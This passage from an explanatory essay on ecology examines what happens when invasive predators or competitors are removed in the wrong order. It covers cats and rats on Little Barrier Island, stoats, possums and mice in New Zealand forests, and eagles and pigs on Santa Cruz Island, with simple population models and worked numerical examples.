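The jump after 2004 is good evidence that rats had been killing most of the young on the high ground. A change in the weather or the sea could explain it only if the change began in the same winter as the baiting and then lasted. Pierce reports in *Kiore (Rattus exulans) impact on Pycroft's petrels and little shearwaters* that Pycroft's petrel, a close relative, also raised more young after managers removed Pacific rats from its breeding grounds.

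But rats might have killed just as many chicks if there had never been any cats. Only the fall in breeding success after 1980 bears on whether cats had been suppressing the rats, and the evidence for that fall is weaker. Success was still 31% in 1981–82, after the cats had gone, although rats breed so fast that a large release should have begun to show by then. The published record has no seasons between 1985 and 1997. By 2001 the team had also lost access to many of the original burrows and had set up new ones farther east, at a similar altitude, so part of the comparison is between different places.

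Breeding success can also vary widely without any change in the number of cats. In the high burrows on Whenua Hou, it ranged from 0% to 69% while rats were present. So a few poor seasons on Little Barrier after 1980 could in principle have been due to chance.

Poor feeding at sea is an unlikely explanation, because it should also have affected the low burrows, which did well in 2003. The estimates of how many eggs and chicks rats destroyed also suggest that rats were the cause. However, there is no count of the rats from before and after the cats were removed. Griffiths and colleagues present an increase in rats at high altitude as a hypothesis that would explain the petrels' failure.

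A before-after control-impact experiment would have counted rats and petrels on Little Barrier and on a similar island that kept its cats. Russell and colleagues wrote that ecologists still needed to measure rat density and seabird survival before and after a cat eradication. Searches for mesopredator release elsewhere have often failed to find it. When rats were eradicated from Little Barrier, botanists counted seedlings there and on two islands that still had rats, so they could attribute the increase in more than a dozen plant species to the rat eradication with some confidence.

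Cats probably suppressed the rats, and the petrels' breeding probably suffered after the cats were removed. The size of that effect is uncertain, and other factors may have contributed to the drop from 32% to 9%.

### The mesopredator release model

Ecologists had described this possibility mathematically eight years earlier. In *Cats protecting birds* (1999), Courchamp, Langlais and Sugihara modelled an island with birds, rats and cats. Fan, Kuang and Feng (2005), in *Cats protecting birds revisited*, restate the equations, which are equivalent to these:

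dB/dt = r_b B (1 − B/K_b) − η_b R × B/(S + B) − μ_b C × B/(B + R)

dR/dt = r_r R (1 − R/(S/η_s + B/η_b)) − μ_r C × R/(B + R)

dC/dt = r_c C (1 − C/(B/μ_b + R/μ_r))

B, R and C are the numbers of birds, rats and cats, and S is the amount of other food available to rats, such as seeds and insects. The left side of each line is the rate at which a population changes. The three r's are the species' growth rates when nothing limits them.

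In the equation for birds, growth slows as their number approaches K_b, the most the island can support. The next term subtracts the birds that rats eat. A rat that ate only birds would eat η_b of them in a given time, and the model multiplies this by the share of birds in the food available to rats. The last term does the same for cats, with μ_b as the number a cat would eat if it ate only birds and B/(B + R) as the share of birds among its prey.

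The rat population grows towards the number that birds and other food can support, minus the rats that cats kill. η_s is how much other food a rat would eat if it ate nothing else, and μ_r is how many rats a cat would kill if it hunted only rats. The cat population grows towards the number that birds and rats together can support.

Removing the cats deletes the last term from the line for birds, but the rats then increase from R₀ to some higher number R₁. For a given number of birds, the total toll rises if

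η_b (R₁ − R₀)/(S + B) > μ_b C/(B + R₀)

The left side is the extra risk to each bird from rats, and the right side is the risk it no longer faces from cats. Removing cats is therefore more likely to harm the birds where rats increase greatly, where each rat eats many birds, and where cats are few or eat mainly rats.

In this model, either cats or rats alone can exterminate the birds. All three species can also persist together, and in some cases the cats keep the rats from exterminating the birds. Courchamp and colleagues concluded that managers should study an island carefully before removing its cats.

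When birds are a small part of what rats can eat, unchecked rats kill about the same number of birds however much other food there is. Doubling the other food roughly doubles the number of rats the island can support but halves the share of birds in each rat's diet. Reproducing the difference between the summit and the lower slopes of Little Barrier would require the rats at altitude to prefer birds more strongly, which is close to what Imber and colleagues suspected.

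Fan and colleagues found the original equations unrealistic in places. If there are no birds, for instance, each cat kills the same number of rats however scarce the rats become. Their own version allows for the time that predators spend searching for prey, handling it and getting in one another's way. It still produces mesopredator release, in a mild form that can leave fewer birds and a severe form that exterminates them. Rearranged, their condition for the severe form is

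r < a₁R/(1 + σR)

where r is the birds' growth rate when they are rare, a₁ is how efficiently rats find and catch birds, σ is how much rats interfere with one another, and R is the number of rats that other food alone can support. In words, the birds die out if rats can live without them and kill the last few faster than those few can breed. If the birds breed faster than that, removing the cats cannot exterminate them in this model, though it may raise or lower their numbers.

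### The break-even rule

A manager can compare the two tolls without solving any of these equations. Suppose there are C cats, each taking c chicks a year, and R₀ rats, each taking m. Together they take C × c + R₀ × m. After the cats have gone there are R₁ rats, which take R₁ × m. Removal increases the losses when the second figure is larger than the first, which means when

(R₁ − R₀) × m > C × c

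Removing the cats harms the prey if the additional rats kill more prey than the cats did. The break-even number of rats is R₀ + C × c/m.

On an invented island, 10 cats eat 20 chicks each and 1,000 rats eat 0.2 each, so each species takes 200 chicks, 400 in all. If the rats increase to 3,000 once the cats are gone, they take 600 chicks and the birds are worse off. With 2,000 rats (1,000 + 200/0.2), losses would be the same as before the cats were removed. Each cat in this example does as much damage as 100 rats. The equivalent estimate for Christmas Island is 77 rats.

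The rule assumes that each rat keeps eating the same number of chicks, but the results on Little Barrier and Whenua Hou suggest that this number can vary greatly with altitude and from year to year. The rule also requires measuring both predators' tolls in the same unit, which is hard when one kills adults and the other kills only their young.

### Counting adults as well as chicks

A petrel that reaches breeding age has survived several dangerous years, so losing it harms the population more than losing a chick. Russell and colleagues included this in a model of medium-sized petrels. In their model, cats kill adults and young, while rats kill only young. Early on, 34% of fledglings die, and 20% of the survivors die in each of five years at sea. That leaves 0.66 × 0.8⁵, or about 22%, to reach breeding age. On those figures, replacing one adult takes between four and five fledglings.

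In the invented example, if the 10 cats killed 200 adults instead of 200 chicks, the loss would be equivalent to about 925 chicks, and the break-even point would rise from 2,000 rats to about 5,600.

In the simulations by Russell and colleagues, cats drove the seabirds to extinction within about 50 years, whereas rats alone reduced them to a lower but stable number. Killing 20% of the cats each year did not save the birds, but killing 80% a year, which amounts to a five-year eradication, saved them even in the version with plentiful food, where rats increased strongly afterwards. The result held when the team varied its estimates by 10% in either direction. It may not hold for small forest birds, which have shorter lives and depend more on each year's young.

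Russell and colleagues note that Rayner's team had no figures for adult survival, so the 2007 study could not establish how the petrel population as a whole changed. A rough calculation is still possible. In the 1975–76 season a ranger counted 156 petrels killed by cats along 8 kilometres of track. The island had about 50 kilometres of track, and for each body on a track there were about four more off it, which gives roughly 4,900 dead petrels. By comparison, a fall in breeding success from 33% to 13% among 50,000 pairs would mean 10,000 fewer fledglings a year, equivalent to about 2,200 birds of breeding age.

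By this estimate, the cats did the population more harm than the extra rats did later. But cats were killing birds at close to their peak rate in 1975–76, many of the birds they killed had not yet bred, and the survival rates come from larger petrels. If cats normally killed fewer than about 2,200 birds a year, removing them did this species more harm than good. Imber and colleagues thought that the removal had temporarily reversed a slow decline, because more young birds lived to breed, but that by 2003 too few chicks were surviving to replace the adults that died.

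The evidence is much clearer for the black petrel, which also nests on Little Barrier. Before 1980, cats killed up to 67% of its young as they emerged from their burrows, and in some years more than a quarter of the adults at the colony. Griffiths and colleagues report an estimated 50 to 100 pairs before the cat eradication and up to 600 now. In 1996, with rats still present, nearly 72% of its breeding attempts succeeded. Removing the cats therefore helped the black petrel a great deal, although it reduced the breeding success of another petrel.

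### The second removal, and whether it could have come first

Eradicating the rats reversed the harm to Cook's petrel and brought gains that the cat eradication alone had not. Skinks, small lizards, had apparently declined between the two removals, perhaps also because of the rats. Within nine years of the rat eradication, traps were catching 18 times as many. Managers had moved kākāpō, a rare flightless parrot, to the island in 1982 but had to remove them in 1998 because rats ate their eggs and chicks. The parrots returned in 2012.

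In the invented example, removing the rats as well reduces losses from the original 400 chicks each year to zero. Removing only the cats at first, which may have been a mistake, leads to 200 extra chick deaths for each year between the removals. Over 24 years, the gap on Little Barrier, that would be 4,800 chicks, which the birds would recover in 12 years with neither predator. This recovery is possible only if the prey survives until the second removal. Cook's petrels were numerous and long-lived enough to survive two decades of poor breeding, but a small population of a short-lived bird might not have been.

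Eradicating the rats first was probably not possible in 1980. Fan and colleagues note that people once thought this approach impossible, and that it became routine on fairly large islands only later. Whenua Hou, less than half the size of Little Barrier, lost its Pacific rats in 1998. Poisoning rats locally was possible much earlier. Imber, Harrison and Harrison describe how baiting part of another island, Moutohora, stopped rats from killing petrel chicks there in 1970 and 1971. Managers on Little Barrier could perhaps have protected some of the summit burrows this way, but they would have had to keep laying bait.

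Negotiations, as well as technical limits, delayed the Little Barrier eradication. Some Māori regard kiore as a treasure, and researchers told the NZ Herald that the Department of Conservation had put off the eradication for ten years while it tried to reach agreement with Ngāti Wai, the local iwi (tribe). Before the baiting, Ngāti Wai took a couple of hundred rats to the mainland.

It is also unclear whether removing the rats first would have been better. Without rats, the cats might have switched to birds, as Fan and colleagues warn. They might also have starved, since rats were their main food while Cook's petrels were at sea, leaving fewer cats to prey on the petrels when they returned in spring. Nobody has tested which would have happened on Little Barrier. Black petrels would also have been exposed to cats until the rats could be removed, and Griffiths and colleagues think the species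 would probably have disappeared from the island without the cat eradication.

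## New Zealand forests: rats and mice after the removal of their competitors

Little Barrier had no controlled experiment, but ecologists in New Zealand later ran one with stoats as the predator instead of cats. *Unexpected consequences of control* (Ruscoe, Ramsey and colleagues, 2011) found that killing stoats made no measurable difference to rat numbers, but that rats increased when the team removed possums, which compete with them for food.

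### Four invaders and what they eat

Stoats are slender relatives of weasels that hunt rats, mice, rabbits and birds. Brushtail possums are Australian marsupials that eat mainly leaves, but also fruit, flowers, insects and eggs. Ship rats climb well and eat fruit, seeds, insects, eggs and chicks. House mice eat seeds, insects and small lizards.

A food-web diagram of these species shows stoats reducing the numbers of rats and mice. It also shows possums reducing rats, and rats reducing mice, through competition for food. Removing stoats, possums or rats could therefore allow the species they suppress to increase.

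In *Insights paper*, a review of New Zealand's introduced predators for the Department of Conservation, Norbury, Glen and colleagues (2024) write that earlier theory and fieldwork on release had concentrated on predators and their prey, and that models of New Zealand forests predicted more rats after stoat control.

### The experiment and its results

Ruscoe and colleagues repeated a before-after control-impact experiment at several sites. In that design, if rats triple at the treated sites in a good seeding year but double at the untreated ones, only the difference counts as an effect of the treatment. Repeating the comparison makes it less likely that one unusual patch of forest skews the result.

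Rats increased after possums were removed, and mice increased after rats were removed. Controlling stoats had no measurable effect on rats or mice. Ruscoe and colleagues concluded that competition dominated the interactions among the four species more than predation did.

A likely reason is that food limits the rodents, so many of the rats that stoats eat would have starved anyway. There was similar doubt about whether cats limited rabbit numbers on Macquarie. Removing possums, by contrast, leaves more food for the rats, so the forest can support more of them.

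Unlike in the other two results, there may have been a real response to stoat removal that was too small or too variable for the experiment to detect, since the result was "no measurable response". The result also covers only the forests and years that the team studied, and a later study elsewhere in New Zealand reached a different answer.

### Where stoats may matter after all

Whitau, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of altitude, seedfall and control operations on rat abundance*, analysed footprints that animals left in tracking tunnels in seven southern beech forests in the north of the South Island from 1998 to 2016. Rat tracks became more frequent where managers trapped stoats and their relatives, even after the analysis allowed for altitude and the beech seed crop. The team suggested mesopredator release as the explanation and noted the contrast with earlier studies in North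 Island forests.

This was not an experiment, so something else that changed along with the trapping might explain part of the increase. At Craigieburn, another South Island beech forest, ship rats invaded after 2010. Harris and Kelly propose two causes, more frequent years of heavy seeding and warmer winters, but could not test whether stoat trapping had contributed. If trapping expanded over the same years that the climate began to suit rats, an apparent release in records from many sites could be partly due to the weather.

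Beech forests could be different, however, because beech trees produce huge seed crops in some years and little seed in others. After a heavy crop, rats have plenty of food, so those killed by stoats would probably have survived otherwise. Norbury and colleagues call the evidence on stoats and rodents mixed and say the outcome depends on food.

The disagreement matters to managers because stoats are easier to control than rats. In the same seven forests, intensive snap trapping did not significantly reduce the rats, but poisons did. Whitau and colleagues therefore advise considering whether stoats or rats threaten the local wildlife more before trapping stoats without effective rat control.

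### Possums and rats in other forests

Other studies support the finding that fewer possums can mean more rats. Sweetapple and Nugent (2007), in *Ship rat demography and diet following possum control*, tracked rats in one North Island forest for 14 years, during which managers dropped possum poison from the air in 1994 and 2000. They concluded that possum control may increase rat numbers in some native forests, which would reduce the overall benefit of the control. Ross and Sam, in *The effect of density-dependence on foraging dominance between two pest species*, report that rat numbers more than doubled at some sites within two years of possum control.

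These increases are odd because aerial poisoning usually kills rats too. *Rodent management in Aotearoa New Zealand* explains that 1080, the main poison, is the only method that can control ship rats over tens of thousands of hectares. But rats repopulate the forest quickly afterwards, while possums breed slowly, so for a few years the surviving rats have a forest with few possums.

### How rats hold down mice

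Rats do more than compete with mice for seeds. Bridgman (2012), in *Interactions between ship rats and house mice*, found that mice were heavier where managers controlled rats, and argues that fear of rats restricts the mice's access to food. Rats may also kill mice. Norbury and colleagues attribute part of the increase in mice after rat control to the end of this killing, so the term "competitor release" is slightly too narrow.

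The clearest case is Tawharanui, a 500-hectare sanctuary north of Auckland, where managers built a fence and removed the larger invasive mammals but not the mice. *Responses of house mice to the removal of mammalian predators and competitors* (Goldwater, Perry and Clout, 2012) compares mice trapped there in 2001, before the removals, with mice trapped in 2007. Mouse density had risen in three of four habitats. Mice had become abundant in the forest, where the first survey had caught none.

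Managers had removed predators as well as rats, so the higher mouse density alone does not show which removal caused the increase. Two other findings point towards competition with rats. The team caught no mice where ship rats were present on a forest trap line outside the fence, and the sanctuary's mice had become heavier, which suggests that each had more to eat. However, mice that no longer have to hide from predators can also spend more time feeding.

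### Controlling both species can still increase the weaker one

Mice can increase even while managers are killing them along with the rats. Caut, Casanovas and Virgos (2007), in *Rats dying for mice*, showed with a mathematical model that the weaker competitor can gain more from the loss of the stronger species than it loses to the control. They tested the idea against data from rodent eradications on islands. When the weaker competitor increases, animals that both species eat may decline.

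The model adds deaths from control to the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard description of competition. Lozano, Casanovas and colleagues (2013), in *The competitor release effect applied to carnivore species*, extended it to three species. For rats (R) and mice (M), with a separate rate of control for each, it becomes:

next R = R + r_R R (1 − (R + aM)/K_R) − w_R R

next M = M + r_M M (1 − (M + bR)/K_M) − w_M M

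As in the model of cats, rats and birds, r is a growth rate and K is the number the forest could support, here with the other species absent. Managers kill a share w of each population in one period. The effect of one rat on the mice is b. If b is 0.8, a rat uses up as much of what mice need as 0.8 of a mouse would. The letter a is the effect of one mouse on the rats.

Populations stop changing when births balance deaths. If both species persist, that happens when

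R + aM = K_R (1 − w_R/r_R)

M + bR = K_M (1 − w_M/r_M)

The right side of each line is the species' effective capacity, the number at which its population would settle under control if it lived alone. Killing lowers this number, but by less for a species that breeds fast.

Suppose that the forest can support 100 of either species, that b is 0.8 and that a is 0.2. Without control, the two conditions are

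R + 0.2M = 100

M + 0.8R = 100

The second equation gives M = 100 − 0.8R. Substituting this into the first gives 0.84R = 80, so there are about 95 rats and 24 mice. If managers eradicate only the rats, the mice increase to 100.

Now suppose managers control both species, which halves the rats' effective capacity to 50 and cuts the mice's to 80. The same steps give 0.84R = 34, or about 40 rats, and 48 mice. The mouse population has doubled even though managers are killing mice. The table shows how the result changes with how much effort goes into controlling mice.

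| Control | Rats' effective capacity | Mice's effective capacity | Rats | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 95 | 24 |
| Rats only | 50 | 100 | 36 | 71 |
| Both, weak on mice | 50 | 80 | 40 | 48 |
| Both, stronger on mice | 50 | 60 | 45 | 24 |
| Both, equal cut in capacity | 50 | 50 | 48 | 12 |

Each unit of capacity that the rats lose adds about 0.95 mice (0.8/0.84), and each unit that the mice lose removes about 1.19 (1/0.84). Mice therefore increase whenever control reduces their capacity by less than 0.8 times as much as it reduces the rats' capacity. In this example the rats lose 50 units, so managers would have to reduce the mice's capacity by more than 40 units to bring the number of mice below its original level.

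Killing the same share of both species doesn't guarantee that. If managers kill a quarter of each population per period, and the growth rates are 0.5 for rats and 1.25 for mice, the effective capacities are 50 and 80, so the mice's faster breeding is enough to produce the doubling.

The increase also takes time. With those rates, the mice first drop from 24 to about 18, because managers start killing them while most of the rats are still there. The mice do not exceed 24 until the fourth period. A team that stopped counting after one or two periods would record a decline in both species.

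Whether native wildlife benefits depends on what each rodent eats. In the example there are about 55 fewer rats and 24 more mice, so a native species gains unless a mouse does it more than 2.3 times as much harm as a rat. Mice are unlikely to do that much harm to most forest birds, but they may to small lizards and insects, because mice can reach prey that larger predators cannot. Norbury and colleagues expect replacing rats with mice to help forest birds overall and harm these smaller animals, though few studies have measured the net result.

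Lozano and colleagues applied the model to badgers, pine martens and red foxes, with all three killed equally. Foxes have the highest growth rate, 1.1 against 0.57 for martens and 0.46 for badgers. Under moderate control and strong competition, the number of simulated foxes could double while badgers and martens declined or died out. These are predictions, and the team had to assume that all three species competed equally because no one had measured how strongly each affects the others.

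### Why control is often unequal

An operation can hit one species harder because of differences in breeding, or because the poison works better on that species. On Lord Howe Island, off eastern Australia, managers used the anticoagulant warfarin against rats. In *The control of introduced Rattus rattus L. on Lord Howe Island*, Billing (2000) fed warfarin to captured animals in a laboratory. All the rats died within 12 days, but all the mice survived 21 days of the same dose. Spreading that bait for both rodents would in practice control only the rats, which corresponds to the row of the table in which mice triple.

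The stronger species may reach traps first. Russell, Caut and colleagues (2014), in *Invasive rat interactions and over-invasion on a coral atoll*, trapped ship rats and the smaller Pacific rats on Honuea, a 28-hectare island in French Polynesia. Captures of ship rats peaked on the first day and captures of Pacific rats on the third, as though ship rats had been keeping Pacific rats from the traps. The evidence is weak, because a statistical model without this effect fitted the captures slightly better than one with it. The two models also gave different results for which species made up most of the survivors, and a cyclone ended the eradication before anyone could find out which was right.

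### Stoats after the removal of cats and ferrets

Stoats are the weaker competitor where they live alongside feral cats and ferrets, which can also kill them. *Niche partitioning in a guild of invasive mammalian predators* describes an experiment on two areas of farmland 15 kilometres apart in Hawke's Bay, in the North Island. Each area had 40 cameras, about 500 metres apart. Over three weeks in 2014, trappers removed 17 cats and 18 ferrets from one area and left the other alone. The share of camera sites that cats used fell by 82%, and the share that ferrets used fell by 76%.

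Before the trapping, the cameras in the treated area recorded no stoats. Six months later, they recorded stoats at 14% of the stations and detected them more often than any other predator. Detections in the untreated area did not change significantly.

That 14% amounts to five cameras. The treated area had only 11 detections of all predators combined that month, and one stoat may have visited several cameras. There was also only one treated area, so any local event there could look like an effect of the trapping. The season could also explain the result, since the last survey took place in late spring, when fledgling birds may change where and when stoats hunt.

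Stoats may also have become bolder instead of more numerous. Elsewhere in the study, they were active almost entirely by day, when cats were least active and ferrets were absent. The lure in front of each camera smelled partly of ferret, and stoats approached it in daylight but never at night. With most of the cats and ferrets gone, stoats already there might have started to visit places they used to avoid. That change could still harm native birds, but it would not be a release in the strict sense.

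The result is therefore a reason to watch for stoats after removing larger predators, but it is much weaker evidence than the increases in rats and mice in the replicated experiment.

### The national programme

New Zealand's government launched Predator Free 2050 in 2016. Its target list grew to seven species: possums, stoats, ferrets, weasels and three kinds of rat. Mice were not on the list, possibly by accident. According to Norbury and colleagues, participants at a 2012 planning workshop apparently used "rats" to mean rats and mice, and people later took the word literally.

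In 2024 Norbury and colleagues advised the programme to add mice, feral cats and hedgehogs to its targets while it is still developing its methods, so that it would cover all ten introduced predatory mammals. They advised this partly because of the risk of removing only some of the species. They also judged that with current methods the country could plausibly eradicate possums from its main islands, and perhaps ferrets. They considered the other mainland targets beyond current capability, with ship rats the closest to feasible and mice the furthest.

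If managers removed each species as soon as they could, they would follow almost exactly the order that the forest experiment gives reason to avoid. They would remove possums first, which can let rats increase, and then remove rats well before mice, which can let mice increase. Removing ferrets early might also help stoats, though Norbury and colleagues think the benefits would probably outweigh that drawback.

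Mice are hard to eradicate because 1080 does not kill them reliably and the law restricts aerial use of the more effective brodifacoum on the mainland. Working from the ground would require access to every building in the country. But if mice are left, they interfere with the devices that detect surviving rats, which makes it nearly impossible to confirm that the rats have gone. Norbury and colleagues consider the extra expense of including mice modest where an operation already targets rats.

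Other invaders can also feed on the extra mice. Weasels got into the fenced Brook Waimarama Sanctuary, in the South Island, and within a year reached the highest weasel density recorded in New Zealand. Trappers caught 73 in less than a year, but this didn't reduce the population enough. A baiting operation aimed at the mice finally eliminated the weasels. Norbury and colleagues warn that weasels and mice could replace stoats and rats across the landscape, with unknown consequences.

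The government did not at first take the advice to expand the list. Its 2025 consultation document proposed keeping the seven species and continuing to study the other three (quoted in McGuinness Institute, 2025). It treated eradicating feral cats as unfeasible for now. Public support then changed more than the technical difficulty did, and the conservation minister reversed the decision that November, after most submissions on the subject had supported including cats (RNZ, 2025).

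The Department of Conservation's current strategy, *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (March 2026), adds feral cats to the targets and puts mice and hedgehogs on a research list, partly to learn how they are likely to respond when other predators disappear. It favours eliminating several species together where that is "achievable, worthwhile and sustainable", and keeping predator numbers down elsewhere in the meantime.

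That approach reduces the risk that removing one target species will let another surge. Mice are not on the target list, so they would remain even if every listed species were eradicated. In some places, mice have done so much damage after a rat eradication that removing the rats brought no ecological benefit, according to Norbury and colleagues. In the South Island's Perth Valley, cameras recorded a steady rise in mice for four years after an aerial 1080 operation.

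The department has until about 2030 to find out how common such increases are before it considers expanding the programme across the country. By then it also wants a plan comparing the costs and risks of different ways to expand. Norbury and colleagues recommend concentrating on fewer sites in the meantime and removing several species at each. They also advise against a national expansion until trials show that removing only some of the predators does not cause unintended harm.

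## Santa Cruz Island, California: why eagles were removed before pigs

In New Zealand's forests, the main danger of removing one invader was that a competitor would increase. On Santa Cruz Island, off southern California, managers feared that killing the feral pigs would endanger a native fox even if no other species increased. Golden eagles ate both pigs and foxes, and without pigs they might hunt more foxes. So managers spent years catching eagles before anyone started killing the pigs.

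Santa Cruz covers 249 square kilometres. The Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, owns about three-quarters of it and the US National Park Service owns the rest. The island fox weighs about two kilograms and lives only on six of California's Channel Islands, with a separate subspecies on each.

### How pigs endangered foxes

People brought pigs to Santa Cruz in the 1850s, but golden eagles became a problem only in the 1990s. Bald eagles may have kept them away until hunting and the pesticide DDT wiped out the islands' bald eagles by 1960, according to UC Santa Cruz's *On California's Channel Islands, native predators became prey* (2001). Golden eagles from the mainland then settled there and fed their young many piglets. The eagles are not strictly invaders, because they flew there themselves.

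The eagles also ate foxes. Coonan, Guglielmino and Shea (2015) report in *Island Fox Recovery Program* that Santa Cruz had as many as 2,000 adult foxes in 1994 and only 50 to 60 in 2000. On the neighbouring islands of San Miguel and Santa Rosa, 15 foxes remained on each. Eagles killed 19 of the 21 radio-collared foxes that died on Santa Cruz between 1993 and 1995.

Pigs and foxes hardly compete for food, but more pigs support more eagles, which kill more foxes. Ecologists call this apparent competition because two prey species that harm each other through a shared predator appear to be competitors. Gary Roemer, the biologist who documented the foxes' decline, credits the theory to Robert Holt in an interview with Sridhar (2017, *Revisiting Roemer et al. 2002*). Franck Courchamp, who had modelled how cats protect birds from rats, used the name "hyperpredation" for a model in which rabbits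 feed cats that then kill seabirds.

Apparent competition can be very one-sided. Pigs have large litters throughout the year, and a piglet that survives grows too big for an eagle to kill. Foxes have one small litter a year, are active by day and remain the right size for an eagle all their lives. The island's spotted skunks mostly escaped the eagles because they come out at night. Their numbers rose because the eagles had reduced the foxes they compete with, an effect called competitor release.

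### Why the order mattered

Over the years, pigs harmed foxes by supporting a larger population of eagles, which also hunted foxes. But from day to day, pigs gave foxes some protection, because an eagle that caught a piglet had less need to catch a fox. Removing the pigs would end that protection immediately, while the eagles might take years to starve or leave.

In the long run, removing the pigs should help the foxes, but a population of fewer than a hundred might not last that long. The number of foxes killed in a year is

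number of eagles × animals each eagle kills × foxes' share of those animals

Suppose that 10 eagles each kill 40 animals a year and that one in ten of those animals is a fox, for a total of 40 foxes a year. If the pigs disappeared and foxes came to make up half the kill, the same eagles would kill 200 foxes a year. If managers caught eight of the eagles first, the remaining two would kill eight foxes a year while there were pigs and 40 a year without them, as many as all ten eagles killed when there were pigs.

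Courchamp, Rosie Woodroffe and Roemer made a similar argument in *Science* in November 2003, when trappers had caught most of the eagles and pig hunting was due to begin. Their model predicted that eagles would kill more foxes as pigs became scarcer, according to UC Davis' *Fox or Eagle*. According to High Country News' summary of the article, the model also predicted that if managers killed all the pigs but failed to catch all the eagles, the remaining eagles would eat the foxes to extinction. The three scientists concluded that managers had to remove both species "by any and all means", which could include shooting eagles.

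In an earlier model by Roemer and others, as few as seven eagles could wipe out the Santa Cruz foxes in 6.5 years, even if there were more than 1,000 foxes at the start.

### The dispute over shooting

Federal law protects golden eagles, although the government can grant exceptions. California law allowed no exceptions until 2003, when the state changed it to permit killing eagles for research, including research on the recovery of other threatened species.

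The following year, Tim Coonan, a Park Service biologist, and two colleagues objected to the article in *Science*, and its authors replied. Roemer told Sridhar that his efforts to save the foxes had so upset the Park Service that it more or less blackballed him.

The best evidence that shooting eagles was unnecessary was that trapping them seemed to be working. Annual survival of wild foxes on Santa Cruz had risen to 80% by 2003, enough for a stable or growing population. Latta, Driscoll and colleagues (2005), in *Capture and Translocation of Golden Eagles from the California Channel Islands*, concluded that moving eagles to the mainland was an effective alternative to killing them. They also noted that nobody had enough data to say how many eagles the foxes could withstand.

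However, the remaining eagles were still dangerous. Coonan et al. (2005) report that eagles killed seven of 12 captive foxes within five weeks of their release on Santa Cruz in 2002 and 2003. Unlike foxes raised in captivity, wild foxes had become less active by day during the years of eagle attacks. The 80% survival rate may therefore have been partly due to the caution of the remaining wild foxes.

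### Catching the eagles and killing the pigs

Latta and colleagues estimate that 27 golden eagles lived on the three northern islands when trapping began in 1999. By April 2000 they had caught 13, using remotely triggered nets baited with pig carcasses. The eagles were hungry enough to take carrion after a drought had killed many pigs and managers had removed the last 9,000 sheep. Fennel, an introduced herb, spread once the sheep were gone.

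Then the money ran out for several months. By the time the trappers returned, rain had come, piglets were plentiful again and the eagles ignored the bait. Some had also become wary after seeing other eagles caught. The trappers had to learn each bird's habits. Catching one member of a pair was often not enough. In three of the eight cases where they caught only the male, a new male arrived within three days.

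Two helicopter campaigns in 2002 caught no eagles. By August 2003 the team had removed 31 eagles, but 13 known birds remained, up from 10 after the first season. New eagles had kept appearing, some probably from the mainland.

The drought suggests that killing the pigs first would have made the eagles easier to trap. But hungry eagles would also have had more reason to hunt foxes, which managers wanted to prevent.

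The trappers also worried that relocated eagles would fly back, because in an earlier study 12 of 14 eagles moved more than 400 kilometres had returned within a year. They released adults at least 550 kilometres away. None of the 11 birds they tracked returned to the islands during the tracking period.

The last pair of eagles evaded capture until 2006. National Geographic (2013) reports that the team tried a fake egg filled with sedative and a robotic dog dressed as a fox before netting the birds from helicopters. Nobody shot any eagles. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (2016) reports that a total of 44 eagles were removed from Santa Cruz and Santa Rosa between November 1999 and July 2006.

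The pig eradication began in 2005, while at least one pair of eagles was still free. The Nature Conservancy's *Endangered Island Foxes Break Record for Fast Recovery* describes how fences divided the island into five zones. Professional hunters cleared the pigs from each zone, killing 5,036 in about 15 months, and the last known pig died in January 2007. So managers removed most of the eagles first, then the pigs and the last eagles at the same time.

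Wild turkeys had meanwhile multiplied on the island, for reasons that remain unclear. The Nature Conservancy began eradicating them in late 2006, partly because they might replace piglets as food for eagles.

### The nest of the Laguna Pair

The overlap allowed a small test of the prediction. In *Does the Order of Invasive Species Removal Matter?* (2009), Paul Collins, Brian Latta and Roemer examined prey remains from eagle nests. One pair, which they call the Laguna Pair, nested in the same canyon before the pig eradication and again in 2006.

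| Share of prey by weight | Foxes | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Five other nests, before pig removal | 5.3% | 35.8% |
| Laguna Pair, before | 17.5% | 3.4% |
| Laguna Pair, after | 51.5% | 48.5% |

Before the eradication, the Laguna Pair had eaten mostly pig. In June 2006 their nest held the remains of 13 foxes, 11 ravens and 12 seabirds. The island had an estimated 264 foxes that year, so this one pair had taken the equivalent of about 5% of them.

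If the pair needed the same weight of food as before, it was killing about three times as many foxes. If every eagle responded the same way, removing the pigs would increase the number of foxes killed unless about two-thirds of the eagles also died or left.

Collins and colleagues consider three other explanations for the change. One is that the pair had always preferred foxes and now found more of them. By the estimates they use, the fox population grew from 137 in 2001 to 264 in 2006. They argue that this increase was tiny compared with the loss of more than 5,000 pigs. A rough calculation supports them. If the pair caught prey in proportion to its abundance, and only the number of foxes had changed, doubling the foxes would have raised their share from 17.5% to about 30%, well short of the actual 51.5%. It would also have reduced the share of birds, which instead rose from almost nothing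 to nearly half.

Alternatively, removing neighbouring eagles may have opened better fox-hunting grounds to the pair. Nobody measured the pair's territory after the pigs had gone, so this can't be ruled out. But both nests were in the same canyon, and nesting eagles in Idaho travelled only about a kilometre from their nests on average.

Evidence on the daily activity of wild foxes indicates that they had become harder for eagles to catch by the time the pigs disappeared. This suggests that the foxes did not become less wary as eagles grew scarce.

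The pigs' disappearance is the most convincing explanation for the Laguna Pair's change of diet. But all the prey items in the statistical test came from these two birds, so even a very significant result is weak evidence about other eagles. The pair had already eaten more foxes than its neighbours, two of which had left no fox remains. Without pigs, other eagles might have turned mainly to birds.

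Later evidence supports the idea that eagles switch prey more than it supports the idea that they switch to foxes. Researchers analysed stable isotopes, which are chemical traces of diet, in eagle feathers collected over several decades. Eagles ate more seabirds and ravens after the pigs had gone, according to The Wildlife Society's *Golden eagle feathers reveal decades of island prey*. *Predation impact on threatened spur-thighed tortoises by golden eagles* reports that golden eagles in Spain turned to other mammals, birds and reptiles after two viral diseases greatly reduced the number of rabbits.

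No one tested the more alarming prediction, that a few remaining eagles would exterminate the foxes, because helicopter crews caught the last pair before the pig eradication was complete. Testing it on purpose would have been reckless. Still, the nest shows that the risk was real enough to justify the years spent trapping.

### The foxes' recovery

The foxes recovered quickly, but managers had also helped them in other ways. Between 1999 and 2008, keepers on the three islands bred 225 pups in captivity and released 254 foxes. On San Miguel and Santa Rosa, they had brought almost every surviving fox into pens, out of eagles' reach. Other teams released 61 young bald eagles on Santa Cruz from 2002 to 2006, hoping they would keep golden eagles away. Nobody can say how much of the recovery was due to removing eagles before pigs.

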